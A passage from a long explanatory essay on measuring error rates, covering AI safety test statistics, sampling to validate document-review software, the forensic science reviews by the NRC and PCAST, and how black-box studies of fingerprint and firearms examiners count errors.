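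In their 2011 paper, they gave more weight to careful design and proof, which may support a belief that a program contains no faults at all. They call the strength of that belief the program's "probability of perfection". Suppose an engineer thinks a program is equally likely to be perfect or to fail once in 1,000 uses. After 2,995 clean tests, she should be about 95 percent sure that it is perfect, and so will never fail however long it runs. This reasoning suits a small program with an exact specification, such as one that checks whether a quoted passage appears in a file. It gives little support for trusting a language model that summarises untidy files, because nobody has good reason to think such a model never errs.

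Another response is to arrange the work so that no single part needs to be so reliable. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidance under which engineers may not assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so plants need separate protection as well. The legal-aid office could enter each deadline by hand in its own calendar when the notice arrives. A deadline missing from a summary would then be less likely to lose a case, so the office could tolerate a higher error rate from the tool.

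Kaur has recently applied the argument about very low rates to AI safety testing, asking when a clean result would at least double the odds that a model's rate of harmful replies is half of some feared level rather than the full level. A clean result on 100,000 independent prompts cannot do this if the feared level is below about 1.4 in 100,000. For harms that rare, Kaur advises laboratories to stop asking for larger test sets and to rely on other evidence. For harms that occur about once in 100 prompts, existing test sets are large enough, provided the prompts are independent and represent real use.

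Better tests can shift this boundary. Kaur imagines a team of expert attackers who would succeed against 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of safe ones. If they fail, that one result multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine. Fixed prompts that draw a harmful response once in 1,000 tries from an unsafe model, and half as often from a safe one, would need about 4,400 clean results to raise the odds as much. These numbers are illustrative, and laboratories rarely report how often their attackers succeed against a model known to be unsafe. The team's attack counts as one trial, even if it includes 100 prompts, because each prompt depends on the replies to the earlier ones.

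### A working example: documents that the software discards

Litigation lawyers already use random samples to measure what software has missed. In American civil cases, each side must hand over the documents that the other has properly requested, and a large company may have millions to search. Since 2012, courts have accepted the use of software to sort them.

Suppose a company collects 1,000,000 documents. Its software marks 100,000 as relevant and discards 900,000. Lawyers read the 100,000 and confirm that 80,000 are relevant. To estimate how many the software missed, they read a random sample of 1,500 discarded documents and find 15 relevant ones, or 1 percent. At that rate, the discard pile contains about 9,000 relevant documents. The software therefore found 80,000 of about 89,000 relevant documents, so its recall, the share of relevant documents that it found, is about 90 percent.

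With 15 relevant documents in a sample of 1,500, the 95 percent interval for the number of missed documents in the discard pile is about 5,000 to 15,000, which puts recall between roughly 84 and 94 percent.

Lawyers call the 1 percent figure "elusion", and it is easy to misread as the share of relevant documents that the software missed. If the software had found only 8,000 relevant documents and the sample had come out the same, recall would have been 47 percent. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, a guide by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, three of them from the review-software company Relativity, warns against this mistake. In one of its examples, a collection of 500,000 documents contains about 10,000 relevant ones, and a sample of 1,500 discards turns up ten. Elusion is only 0.67 percent, but estimated recall is 67 percent, with an interval from 41 to 83 percent. When relevant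 documents are rare, even a large sample contains few of them, so the recall estimate is imprecise.

The method works because every document already exists, the lawyers know how many the software discarded, and each document is either relevant or not. They can therefore draw a random sample and scale the result up to a known total. They need the answer only for this collection, so they don't have to assume that next year's documents will be similar.

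The legal-aid office can use the method for any yes-or-no question about a finished batch of summaries. The deadline tool in the earlier invented test missed one deadline in ten. Over 10,000 files with the same mix, 8,920 summaries would report no deadline, and 100 of them would be wrong. The office could draw a random sample of those 8,920 and read the files in full. A sample of 300 would turn up three or four missed deadlines on average. The office would also need to compare the estimated number of missed deadlines with the number the tool had found, because an error rate of about 1 percent among these summaries might look reassuring even though the tool missed a tenth of all deadlines.

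Lawyers are applying these methods to generative AI. According to Morgan Lewis' *Ground Truth* (2026), existing validation methods still apply when a language model classifies documents, while professional-responsibility standards guide its more interpretive uses. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend excluding from the validation sample any documents the team used to adjust the model's instructions. Reviewers should not know how the model classified each document in the sample. They can then look at where they disagreed with the model and revise their own classifications, but they should log every change.

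Sampling only the discard pile can make the software look too good. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* recommends also sampling the documents reviewers have already read and coded. In the example above, the lawyers rejected 20,000 of the documents the software had marked as relevant. If 5 percent of those rejections were mistakes, the process lost another 1,000 relevant documents, and a sample of the discard pile would not reveal the loss.

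Cameron (2026), in *Comment*, objected when the judge in a mock hearing accepted generative AI review based on its recall and its precision, the share of selected documents that are relevant. Both numbers are only as reliable as the sample and the human judgements used to calculate them, so a court that sees only the numbers can't tell how reliable they are.

An opposing party in a lawsuit may not even get to see the error estimates from spot checks. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, decided in July 2026, LinkedIn used Relativity's generative AI tool to make the final decisions about which documents were relevant, and people checked samples from each category. The plaintiffs asked for the elusion estimates and the error rate. *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (Toal, Chepiga and Gotler, 2026) explains that the court refused because the plaintiffs had pointed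 only to the size of the collection, 204,444 documents, and had not identified a specific deficiency in what LinkedIn had produced.

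## Why did forensic science come to require measured error rates?

For most of the twentieth century, American judges admitted fingerprint, hair and firearms matches in criminal trials without asking for an error rate. A defendant could seldom prove that a particular match was mistaken, much the same obstacle that the plaintiffs in *Schulte v. LinkedIn* faced. Then DNA testing began to expose wrong matches, and scientists who investigated them found that nobody had properly tested some of the methods. The leading scientific reviews now require a measured error rate, though US judges often do not.

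### How examiners justified a match

An examiner compares a mark from a crime scene, such as a fingerprint, with a sample from a suspect and decides whether both came from the same source. According to PCAST's *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), examiners traditionally defended these decisions by citing their training and years of casework. Some testified that they were 100 percent certain or that their error rate was zero. One expert said his error rate was zero because every trial he had testified in had ended in a conviction.

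Written standards also relied on the examiner's confidence. The Association of Firearm and Tool Mark Examiners lets its members declare a common origin when two toolmarks are in "sufficient agreement". It defines this as agreement so close that it is a "practical impossibility" for a different tool to have made the mark. When PCAST objected that the definition was circular, the FBI Laboratory replied that "practical impossibility" is the certainty that exists when there is sufficient agreement.

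Other defenders argued that fingerprints, gun barrels and shoe soles are unique. One study compared careful ink prints from 39 pairs of the same model of running shoe and found small differences between them. PCAST accepted that any two objects differ if someone looks closely enough. But the study did not test whether examiners can tell two shoes apart from the smudged, partial print a burglar leaves.

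Examiners could not work out their error rate from casework, because they rarely learned who had really left a mark. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit nevertheless testified that the rate was one in 11 million, because the agency had made 11 million identifications in 11 years and knew of one mistake. He assumed that every mistake had come to light. The FBI's later tests, on prints with known sources, suggested roughly one error in several hundred. His reasoning was weaker than the legal-aid office's 50 spot checks. It was as if the office had checked no summaries against their files and counted only the mistakes that clients happened to complain about.

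Jurors had no better information about how often examiners made mistakes. In an online experiment, mock jurors estimated that a qualified examiner would wrongly match fingerprints about once in 5.5 million comparisons, and hairs or bitemarks about once in a million.

### What the failures revealed

DNA analysis made it possible to check old conclusions against independent evidence, though early DNA testing was itself unreliable. In 1989 a New York judge excluded it in *People v. Castro* after experts for both sides agreed that the results were unsound, and scientists then developed dependable procedures. By 2016, DNA had cleared 342 convicted people in the United States, including 20 who had been sentenced to death. PCAST reports that roughly half of those convictions relied partly on expert testimony that used untested methods or made invalid claims of accuracy. These cases gave scientists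 a reason to examine the methods themselves, but they can't be used to calculate an error rate, because lawyers tend to seek retesting where they suspect a mistake and usable DNA survives.

Research had suggested that examiners comparing hairs under a microscope would wrongly match two people's hairs about once in 40,000 comparisons. In 2002, FBI scientists used mitochondrial DNA to re-examine 170 comparisons from the agency's criminal cases. Examiners had found the hairs indistinguishable in 80 of them, but the DNA showed that in nine of those 80, or 11 percent, the hairs came from different people.

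That 11 percent is the share of declared matches that were wrong, not the false positive rate. *The Disregarded Necessity* (Saks, 2018) reports that DNA ruled out a common source for 26 hairs and that examiners had called nine of those a match, a false positive rate of 35 percent. A sample of 26 is small, so the true rate could be well above or below 35 percent, but it is almost certainly thousands of times higher than one in 40,000. Some of the other 71 matches may also have been wrong, because many people share the same mitochondrial DNA and the test can exclude a person but cannot identify one.

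The examiners may have followed their procedures perfectly and still been wrong, since hairs from two people can look alike. PCAST counts a coincidental match as an error because it leads to the same wrong conclusion as a careless one. A laboratory that looked only for broken rules would have missed these errors.

The Justice Department and the FBI then began a review of testimony in more than 3,000 hair cases. The first results, in 2015, showed that FBI examiners had given scientifically invalid testimony in over 95 percent of the cases where they had incriminated a defendant at trial. The examiners had overstated what a match proved, for example by saying that the hair could have come from nobody else, but the matches themselves were not necessarily wrong. Some examiners had supported a match by citing the number of successful matches their laboratory had made, although nobody had checked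 those either.

From the 1960s until 2005, the FBI used bullet-lead analysis to decide whether crime-scene bullets came from the same box as a suspect's ammunition, by comparing the chemical elements in each. In 2004 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, found that the laboratory measured the elements reliably but that a match did not show the bullets shared a box. One batch of lead could yield anything from 12,000 bullets to more than 35 million, and lead from different batches could have the same composition. Testimony based on accurate measurements could therefore still be misleading, because nobody had tested whether bullets with similar lead came from the same box. The FBI had carried out about 2,500 of these analyses since the early 1980s.

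Fingerprint examiners had a longer record of success, but in 2004 one of them made a mistake that became public. After the Madrid train bombings, an FBI examiner matched a print from the investigation to Brandon Mayfield, an American in Oregon, with "100 percent certainty". The FBI held Mayfield for two weeks, although the Spanish authorities could not confirm the match. An international committee later blamed confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret evidence to fit what one already believes. Under the pressure of a famous case, the examiner had read ambiguous details as similarities and explained the differences away. A second examiner, who knew the first one's conclusion, agreed.

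Bitemark analysis had problems from the first step. In a 2010 experiment with known biters, skin distorted the marks so much that the same teeth did not leave a consistent impression. In another study, forensic dentists disagreed about whether some injuries were human bitemarks. Levon Brooks and Kennedy Brewer each spent more than 13 years in prison for child murders, almost entirely because of bitemark testimony. DNA then identified the real killer, who confessed to both crimes.

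### What Daubert changed, and what it did not

US courts already had a rule that might have prevented some of this. Under *Frye v. United States*, a 1923 case about an early lie detector, federal judges asked whether a technique had gained general acceptance among experts in its field. Fingerprint examiners accepted fingerprinting, so a judge who treated them as the relevant experts had little reason to exclude it.

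In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court replaced that test in the federal courts. It told trial judges to decide for themselves whether the reasoning behind scientific testimony is valid, and listed five factors to consider: whether the technique has been tested, whether it has been peer reviewed, what its known or potential error rate is, whether standards control its use, and how widely scientists accept it. More than half of the states now have similar rules.

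The error rate is only one factor a judge considers. The court called the inquiry "flexible" and set no maximum rate, so a judge may admit a method whose error rate nobody has measured. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the court extended the judge's duty to technical and other specialised experts, but said that reliability may depend on an expert's personal knowledge or experience.

Some laboratory directors expected *Kumho Tire* to cause trouble for forensic science. Barry Fisher, who ran the Los Angeles County crime laboratory, told a 2009 conference that he had read the decision the day it was issued and thought the courts were about to punish his field. Ten years later, he said, "I'm still waiting." Saks, who tells the story, thinks incentives explain why so little research followed. Judges already admitted examiners' testimony and jurors already believed it, so an examiner had nothing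 to gain from a study that confirmed his accuracy and could lose his standing if the results were bad.

Saks also points out that the FBI, not judges, ended bullet-lead analysis after the scientific review. The FBI had earlier abandoned voice spectrography, which was supposed to identify speakers from pictures of their speech. Arson investigators ran their own tests and dropped nearly 20 supposed signs of a deliberate fire because these could not distinguish arson from an accident.

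### The reviews of 2009 and 2016

Congress ordered a broader review, which the National Research Council published in 2009. Its committee, co-chaired by federal appeals judge Harry Edwards, found that much of the forensic evidence prosecutors were using, including bitemarks and firearm identifications, had no meaningful validation or measured error rate. The committee blamed the whole system for the failures and recommended an independent federal agency for forensic science, laboratories outside the control of police and prosecutors, and research into accuracy and bias.

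In 2015 President Obama asked PCAST what else scientists could do to improve forensic science. PCAST decided that courts needed a clear account of what scientific validity means, and that each method had to be evaluated against it. It defined two kinds of validity to match the wording of the federal evidence rules. Foundational validity corresponds to the requirement for "reliable principles and methods", and validity as applied corresponds to the requirement that the expert "reliably applied" them to the case.

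How a laboratory can establish a method's foundational validity depends on how much judgement the method involves. PCAST calls a method objective if its steps are defined precisely enough that a machine, or a person using little judgement, could carry them out. When scientists analyse one person's DNA, for example, they can measure the accuracy of each step and use population data to calculate how often two people would match by chance. They must still allow for swapped or contaminated samples, which may cause false matches hundreds of times more often than chance does.

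A fingerprint examiner, by contrast, decides which details matter and how much similarity is enough. PCAST calls this a subjective method and says that only black-box studies can establish its validity, because nobody can measure those steps separately. Without such studies, a juror who hears that two patterns match cannot know how much weight to give the match. An American judge made the same point in an early DNA case, saying that the shared pattern might be as common as a picture with two eyes or as rare as the Mona Lisa.

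The legal-aid office's tool falls on the same side of this distinction as the fingerprint examiner, even though one is software and the other is a person. No one has specified how the tool's language model should decide which facts in a client's file are important, so nobody can validate that decision step by step, as a laboratory validates a DNA test.

Validity as applied adds requirements for the particular case. The examiner must have shown, on test items with known answers, that she can use the method accurately. She must keep records that other scientists can review, report the method's error rates, and show that the test samples resembled the evidence in the case. She must not claim more accuracy than the studies found. For example, if a method gives a false positive once in 50 comparisons, she cannot imply that her own match is more certain than that.

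### Why experience and accreditation are not enough

PCAST accepts that experience may qualify a surgeon to judge whether another doctor acted properly in an operation. But how often two different guns leave similar marks is a factual question that examiners can't answer from casework.

Accreditation mostly shows that a laboratory is organised in an approved way. One analysis estimated that at least 50 major American laboratories reported problems such as fraud, destruction of evidence and failed tests between 2005 and 2011, and 28 of them held national accreditation. PCAST adds that pseudosciences also have professional societies, certificates and codes of ethics.

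Proficiency tests come closer to what PCAST wants because they use known answers, but they only show whether one examiner is competent, and laboratories may choose tests that nearly everyone passes. The president of the leading American testing company said publicly that "easy tests are favored by the community." Agreement among examiners doesn't establish accuracy either. Saks recalls a handwriting test in which every examiner gave the same wrong answer.

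### The verdicts, method by method

PCAST evaluated six methods in 2016 and reviewed the Justice Department's case for a seventh, hair comparison. It discussed hair comparison again in a 2017 addendum.

| Method | Foundationally valid? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| DNA from one person, or a simple mixture of two | Yes | Scientists had measured each step |
| DNA from complex mixtures | Only some software, within narrow limits | Analysts' subjective interpretation was unreliable, and tests of the software covered few kinds of mixture |
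| Fingerprints from crime scenes | Yes | Black-box studies existed, though they found more false positives than many jurors would expect |
| Matching ammunition to a particular gun | Not yet | Only one properly designed study existed |
| Matching a print to a particular shoe | No | No suitable studies existed |
| Bitemarks | No | The available studies found high error rates, and the prospects for improvement were poor |
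| Microscopic hair comparison | No | No study established how accurate examiners were |

A "no" in this table can mean that there was evidence against a method or only that there was no evidence for it. Researchers had good evidence against bitemark analysis, but they had no evidence either way on matching a print to a particular shoe. PCAST treated both as invalid for use in court because it presumes a method is unreliable until somebody shows otherwise.

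### The objections

The FBI responded on the day PCAST published its report. It supported more research but said that PCAST had created its own criteria without showing that scientists generally accept them. It also complained that PCAST never said how many studies were enough and had left out many published studies that seemed to qualify.

The National District Attorneys Association (2016), which represents American prosecutors, raised similar objections in a letter to President Obama. It noted that the working group included no forensic scientists, and that its chair, Eric Lander, sat on the board of the Innocence Project, which works to overturn wrongful convictions. The association also defended the methods, citing more than 40 published studies of firearms identification and arguing that bitemarks can help in child-abuse cases where only a few people had access to the child.

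Lander's position was a fair reason to check the group's work carefully, and PCAST had disclosed his unpaid role, but his position did not affect whether the missing studies existed. In the addendum, PCAST (2017) says it invited critics to name any studies it had overlooked. It received 26 responses citing more than 400 papers, most of which it had already reviewed, and none changed its verdicts. In late December 2016, the Justice Department told PCAST that it had no further studies to offer.

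The design of many of the firearms studies helped examiners find the right answer by elimination. PCAST also said that scientific validity should require at least two properly designed studies. Several forensic organisations had said that a subjective method could be valid without such studies, but none described another way to establish validity. A committee on hair evidence admitted that nobody knew the error rate for microscopic comparison and said that this did not make the field less scientific, but PCAST saw the unknown rate as the problem.

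The Justice Department published a longer rebuttal in January 2021. PCAST had justified its standards by treating feature comparison as part of metrology, the science of measurement. The department replied that examiners compare patterns by eye and report conclusions in words, such as "source identification", while the international vocabulary of metrology reserves "measurement" for properties with a magnitude. The department may be right about the vocabulary, but that does not remove the need for an error rate. A pregnancy test also gives an answer in words, and its makers still have to find out how often it is wrong.

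The Department of Justice has a stronger argument about the law. The official commentary on the federal evidence rules says that experience alone can sometimes support expert testimony, and PCAST itself left decisions about admissibility to judges. But the legal standard for admitting testimony doesn't establish how often the examiner is wrong.

The department also denied that validation requires strictly following PCAST's full list of design criteria, or that only black-box studies can establish error rates. Saks, who supports testing, partly agrees and describes two other approaches: measuring how common particular patterns are in the population, as DNA scientists do, and doing basic research on a method's assumptions. The first is close to what PCAST recommends for objective methods. Saks also warns that black-box testing of people can never be finished, because examiners may change how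 they work after the study ends.

The FBI's hair study used real cases instead of specially prepared test items, and it still exposed errors that decades of experience had not. People can therefore reasonably disagree about how to design a study, as long as it includes some independent check on the answers.

### How much has changed

The Justice Department announced in 2016 that it would not follow PCAST's recommendations. The next year, Attorney General Jeff Sessions closed the national commission on forensic science that the government had set up after the 2009 review. Judge Edwards said in 2019 that the country still had no independent body to oversee the field, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Ten Years After Landmark Study, Junk Science Still Pervasive in Death-Penalty Cases* (2025).

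Some laboratories have changed their practice. The FBI Laboratory led the way in testing fingerprint examiners. Houston replaced its police laboratory with an independent centre in 2014, and by 2016 the centre was including blind tests in the ordinary work of its firearms and chemistry staff. The Department of Justice now forbids its fingerprint examiners to claim that a print came from one person to the exclusion of everyone else, or to state a numerical probability without relevant data.

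Courts have gone furthest in limiting testimony about firearms. The Department of Justice lists ten federal and state rulings between 2016 and 2020 that cited PCAST in support of such limits, and gives them as a reason for publishing its rebuttal. In *Abruquah v. State* (2023), Maryland's highest court held that a trial judge should not have let an examiner testify, without qualification, that bullets from a murder scene came from the defendant's gun. Stuckey (2025) assesses the ruling against the factors judges consider, including the error rate, and discusses its possible influence beyond Maryland. The 2025 edition of federal judges' manual on scientific evidence includes the National Academies' *Reference Guide on Forensic Feature Comparison Evidence* (2025).

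These limits usually restrict what an examiner may say and leave the rest of the testimony in place. A new standard also does not reopen older convictions by itself. In 2013, Texas became the first state to let courts re-examine cases when the science changes, according to Science News' *Scientists are fixing flawed forensics that can lead to wrongful convictions*.

Methods with no good evidence behind them also remain in use. In December 2025, Criminal Legal News listed bitemark and shoe-print analysis among the discredited techniques still used in American criminal justice. It also described a newer technique, in which people with as little as two days' training judge from an emergency call whether the caller is guilty. The FBI has twice warned against relying on it. In one case the magazine covers, a mother was sentenced in 2021 to 33 years for murder, and the state's supreme court upheld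 her conviction three years later.

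## How does a black-box study measure error, and can its results be trusted?

PCAST accepted fingerprint comparison because of black-box studies, in which researchers showed examiners pairs of prints without revealing the true sources and counted the wrong answers. The method is simple, but researchers have to choose the pairs, find examiners willing to judge them and decide which answers to include in the error rate. Each choice can change that rate severalfold, and anyone who tests an AI system has to make similar choices.

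Three large American studies illustrate the method. *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011) tested fingerprint examiners, and its results were central to PCAST's verdict. A follow-up, *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (2025), repeated the test with prints from a newer and larger FBI database. *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2022) tested firearms examiners on bullets and on cartridge cases, the metal casings that a pistol ejects when it fires.

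### How researchers build the test

Researchers begin with pairs of prints for which they already know the correct answer. Ulery and colleagues used 356 smudged prints like those left at crime scenes, all from 21 known people. They matched these with clean reference prints to make 744 pairs, 520 from the same finger and 224 from different fingers.

Mislabeling even one pair can spoil the results. To and Cuellar (2026) report in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025* that a misnamed file turned one planned matching pair in the 2025 study into a non-matching one. The final counts reflect the change. If nobody had noticed, every examiner who judged that pair correctly would have been counted as wrong. In the 2011 study, about 23 examiners judged each pair, and there were only six wrong identifications in the whole study. A single matching pair mislabeled as non-matching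 could have multiplied that number.

The non-matching pairs also have to be hard. Two fingerprints picked at random usually look quite different, so examiners could get nearly all such pairs right, and the study would not test them on the cases that lead to wrongful arrests. Ulery and colleagues searched an FBI database covering about 580 million fingers for prints that resembled the crime-scene ones, and chose their non-matching pairs from the difficult results. Monson and colleagues used pistols whose barrels and slides were made one after another, and steel ammunition, which takes marks less readily than brass. For the legal-aid office's deadline tool, the equivalent would be a file with no current deadline but plenty of dates, such as the date of a past hearing.

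Examiners should not know how many pairs match, because they could use the proportion to settle doubtful cases. Monson and colleagues varied the share of matches between 20 and 46 percent. In the 2025 fingerprint study, the researchers planned to give every examiner 20 matching and 80 non-matching pairs, but did not tell them so. A fixed mix is riskier if participants talk to one another. *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* (Guyll, Madon and colleagues, 2023) raises this concern about an earlier firearms study that gave every examiner the same numbers of matches and non-matches.

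Some items should have no match, a design researchers call an open set. In a closed set, every cartridge case has a partner in the packet, so an examiner can pick the closest one without deciding whether it is close enough. That strategy would fail in a real investigation, where the police may have seized the wrong gun. An AI test has the same weakness if it asks which of five dates is the deadline and always includes the right one.

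Researchers also need many examiners and many items to tell a hard pair from a weak examiner. In the 2011 study, each participant judged only 33 non-matching pairs on average. That is enough to estimate the group's error rate but not one person's. By the zero-failure bound, an examiner who got all 33 right could still have a false positive rate of almost 9 percent.

Finally, people with no stake in the result should run the study. The three studies met this requirement least well, since FBI Laboratory staff helped write all of them. But as precautions, Monson and colleagues excluded FBI examiners from taking part and kept the staff who dealt with participants apart from those who prepared and scored the items.

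### Accuracy, repeatability and reproducibility

Accuracy is how often examiners' conclusions agree with ground truth. Repeatability is how often the same examiner reaches the same conclusion when shown the same item again, and reproducibility is how often two examiners agree about the same item. A method can be highly repeatable and still inaccurate, because an examiner may make the same mistake every time.

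*Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2012) measured repeatability by retesting 72 of the original participants after about seven months. Each examiner judged 25 pairs from the first test again without being told that they were repeats. The examiners repeated 89 percent of their identifications and 90 percent of their exclusions, and most of the changed answers became inconclusive. They repeated none of the four wrong identifications that were retested, but they repeated 30 percent of their wrong exclusions.

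A second examiner would catch most wrong exclusions, but fewer than if examiners made mistakes independently. In 2011, examiners wrongly excluded 5.3 percent of the matching pairs they saw. If their mistakes had been independent, two examiners would both have excluded the same matching pair about 0.3 percent of the time (5.3 percent of 5.3 percent). Ulery and colleagues estimated the real figure at 0.85 percent, nearly three times as high, because some distorted prints misled many people.

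### What the three studies found

| | Fingerprints, 2011 | Fingerprints, 2025 | Firearms, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examiners | 169 | 156 | 173 |
| Answers | 17,121 | 14,224 | 8,640 |
| False positive rate | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.66% for bullets, 0.93% for cartridge cases |
| False negative rate | 7.5% | 4.2% | 2.87% for bullets, 1.87% for cartridge cases |
| Who made the wrong identifications | Five examiners made all six | One examiner made most of them | Ten examiners made all 20 with bullets, and 18 made all 26 with cartridge cases |

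Examiners in all three studies wrongly excluded true matches more often than they declared false ones. Ulery and colleagues suggest that this is partly cultural, since fingerprint examiners regard a false identification as the more serious mistake. In their study, 85 percent of examiners made at least one wrong exclusion. Yet 65 percent had said they were unaware of ever having made one in their work since training, so casework had evidently not taught them about these errors.

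A larger database contains more people whose prints happen to resemble the one from the crime scene, so searching it could lead to more false matches. The researchers in the 2025 study found no evidence of an increase. On matching pairs, examiners made a correct identification 62.6 percent of the time. In most of the other cases, they judged the comparison inconclusive or the print too poor to use.

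An average can hide large differences between people. In the firearms study, 139 of the 173 examiners made no errors of either kind when comparing bullets, while the worst performer wrongly matched four of 18 non-matching sets, or 22 percent. Errors were not linked to shorter experience or a particular type of training, so a laboratory could not have identified the weak examiners from their CVs. In the 2025 study, leaving out a single participant would have cut the false positive rate by roughly half or more. A different group of volunteers might therefore have produced a noticeably different rate.

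The firearms percentages differ slightly from the raw counts because Monson and colleagues used a beta-binomial model, which lets each examiner have a different error rate. Examiners wrongly matched 20 of 2,842 non-matching bullet sets, or 0.70 percent. The model's estimate is 0.66 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 0.3 to 1.4 percent.

### What should the errors be divided by?

The percentages in the table do not all have the same denominator, so a reader cannot safely compare them across studies. The six wrong identifications from 2011 show how much this matters. Examiners first decided whether each crime-scene print was clear enough to use, then compared it with the reference print and answered "identification", "exclusion" or "inconclusive". Researchers can divide the six errors by the number of pairs that reached any of these stages:

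| Non-matching pairs included | Calculation | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair shown to an examiner | 6 ÷ about 5,500 | About 1 in 900 |
| Pairs whose crime-scene print the examiner thought clear enough to identify someone | 6 ÷ 4,083 | 1 in 680 |
| Only those on which the examiner then gave a definite answer | 6 ÷ 3,628 | 1 in 604 |

Ulery and colleagues used the middle calculation and rounded the result to 0.1 percent. PCAST used the last one, which leaves out 455 inconclusive answers, and gave an upper 95 percent confidence limit of 1 in 306. The reasoning is the same as for the legal-aid office's clean run of spot checks, except with six errors instead of none. If the true rate were 1 in 306, examiners would average about 12 errors in 3,628 answers, and the chance of seeing six or fewer would be 5 percent. Because the answers were not independent, the limit should be somewhat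 higher.

PCAST wanted jurors to hear the upper limits, including one of 1 in 18 from a study by the Miami-Dade police. A law professor then cited "1 in 18" in the press as the error rate for fingerprint comparison. *On a “Ridiculous” Estimate of an “Error Rate for Fingerprint Comparisons”* (2016) objects that an upper limit is not a best estimate. The Miami-Dade examiners made 42 wrong identifications in 995 definite answers, or 1 in 24. The researchers attributed 35 of the 42 to clerical mistakes, and excluding those leaves 7 in 960, or 1 in 137.

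Whether a study should count clerical mistakes depends on whether anyone would catch them in ordinary work. When an examiner ticks the wrong box, the wrong answer reaches the court unless a colleague notices, regardless of the cause. A mistake that a colleague would notice is therefore little evidence of the error rate of the whole process. AI testers face the same question when a model works out the right date but puts it in the wrong field of a form.

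The 2025 study's false positive rate is quoted as both 0.2 percent and 0.29 percent, and different denominators probably explain this difference too. According to To and Cuellar, examiners gave 11,394 responses on non-matching pairs, and 0.2 percent of these were wrong identifications. But in 17.2 percent of the responses the examiner judged the print unusable, and another 12.9 percent were inconclusive. Only about 70 percent were definite answers, and 0.2 divided by 0.70 is 0.29. If that is how the second figure arose, the two percentages together imply 23 wrong identifications.

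Counting every matching pair shown, the false negative rate fell from 5.3 percent in 2011 to 4.2 percent in 2025. The 2011 rate is 7.5 percent if unusable prints are left out, but the 2025 figure includes them, so comparing 7.5 with 4.2 overstates the improvement.

The right denominator depends on the question. A laboratory should include every comparison if it wants to know how often comparing an innocent person's print ends in a false match, but only definite answers if it wants to know how accurate examiners are when they give one. Neither rate is the probability that a reported match is wrong, because that also depends on how many of the compared prints really match.

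### Are inconclusive answers correct?

Examiners in all three studies often answered "inconclusive", and with non-matching bullets they did so about twice as often as they gave a definite answer. They made 20 wrong identifications, 961 correct eliminations and 1,861 inconclusive judgements. The false positive rate depends heavily on what happens to the last group:

| Treatment of inconclusive answers | Calculation | False positive rate |
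|---|---|---|
| Included in the total, but not as errors | 20 ÷ 2,842 | 0.7% |
| Left out | 20 ÷ 981 | 2.0% |
| Counted as errors | 1,881 ÷ 2,842 | 66% |

Critics say that the usual method, in the first row, in effect marks inconclusive answers as correct. An examiner who answered "inconclusive" every time would have a perfect record. The method can also reward an examiner who would have declared a match in a real case but answers "inconclusive" in the test because it is being scored.

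The last row is hard to defend as a false positive rate, since an examiner who says "inconclusive" has not claimed a match. Some bullets also carry too few marks for a definite answer, and guessing would be worse than answering "inconclusive." Laboratory policies barred 7 percent of the firearms examiners from eliminating a gun based on its individual marks, so they had to answer "inconclusive" even when they could see that the marks differed.

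Some researchers want a panel of experts, or an algorithm, to decide whether each item contained enough information for a definite answer. An inconclusive answer would then count as right for items that lacked enough information and wrong for the rest. Guyll and colleagues point out that a panel could mark an examiner wrong for giving the true answer, and that the panel could be confidently mistaken. They prefer to keep ground truth as the only standard, treat inconclusive answers as neither right nor wrong, and publish the rate of correct answers beside the rate of errors. In an earlier study with a false positive rate of 1 percent, examiners correctly eliminated only 65 percent of the non-matching cartridge cases. A juror who heard only the 1 percent might assume that examiners had correctly eliminated the other 99 percent.

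Inconclusive answers can also be evidence. In the study by Guyll and colleagues, 228 examiners made 1,811 comparisons and answered "inconclusive" for 36 percent of the non-matching pairs but only 6 percent of the matching ones. An inconclusive result therefore made it more likely that the pair came from different guns, and the researchers argue that prosecutors should disclose such results to the defence.

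A dispute about handwriting shows how widely two honest readings of the same data can differ. In a study of 86 document examiners, the published false positive rate was 3.1 percent, or 114 wrong answers in 3,713. Kukucka (2022), in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, removed the inconclusive answers, which raised the rate to 3.6 percent. Adding the cases where an examiner had said that the same person "probably" wrote both samples raised it to 8.2 percent. When he included only examiners who had finished every comparison, the rate was 9.1 percent, or one false positive in 11 judgements.

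The study's researchers responded in *Reply to Kukucka* (Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues, 2022). They corrected his 8.2 percent to 9.3 percent and said they had already published that rate in an appendix, along with several others. They objected to his combining "probably" with "definitely" because examiners use the words to express different strengths of evidence, and they denied that the experiments he cited show jurors ignoring the distinction. Both sides have a point, and readers can judge between them only because the researchers published separate counts for each kind of answer rather than only a single percentage.

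### Do volunteers make fewer errors?

Khan and Carriquiry (2022) argue in *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* that no existing black-box study can establish an error rate for a whole profession, because every one they know of relied on volunteers. Careful examiners may be more willing to volunteer, which would make the published rates too low.

Khan and Carriquiry tried to find out whether the firearms volunteers resembled the experts who testify in court. The study's planning paper limited participation to members of the examiners' professional association who worked in accredited public laboratories. Khan and Carriquiry collected the CVs of 60 firearms experts from a legal database and found that only 38 percent were both current association members and public employees. They acknowledge that these 60 were not a representative sample either.

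The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the study seems not to have enforced those limits. Monson and colleagues state that membership was not required, and 18 of the 157 participants who answered a question about accreditation said their laboratory had none. Participants still selected themselves, since only 173 of the 256 examiners who expressed interest took part once they learned how much work it was.

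The usual reply is that researchers have no better option. Nobody has a list of all the fingerprint examiners in the United States, so Ulery and colleagues called a representative sample "impracticable". Volunteers also don't always perform better. The 72 examiners who returned for the fingerprint retest, most of them volunteers, had a false negative rate of 8.8 percent on the first test, compared with 6.4 percent for those who did not return.

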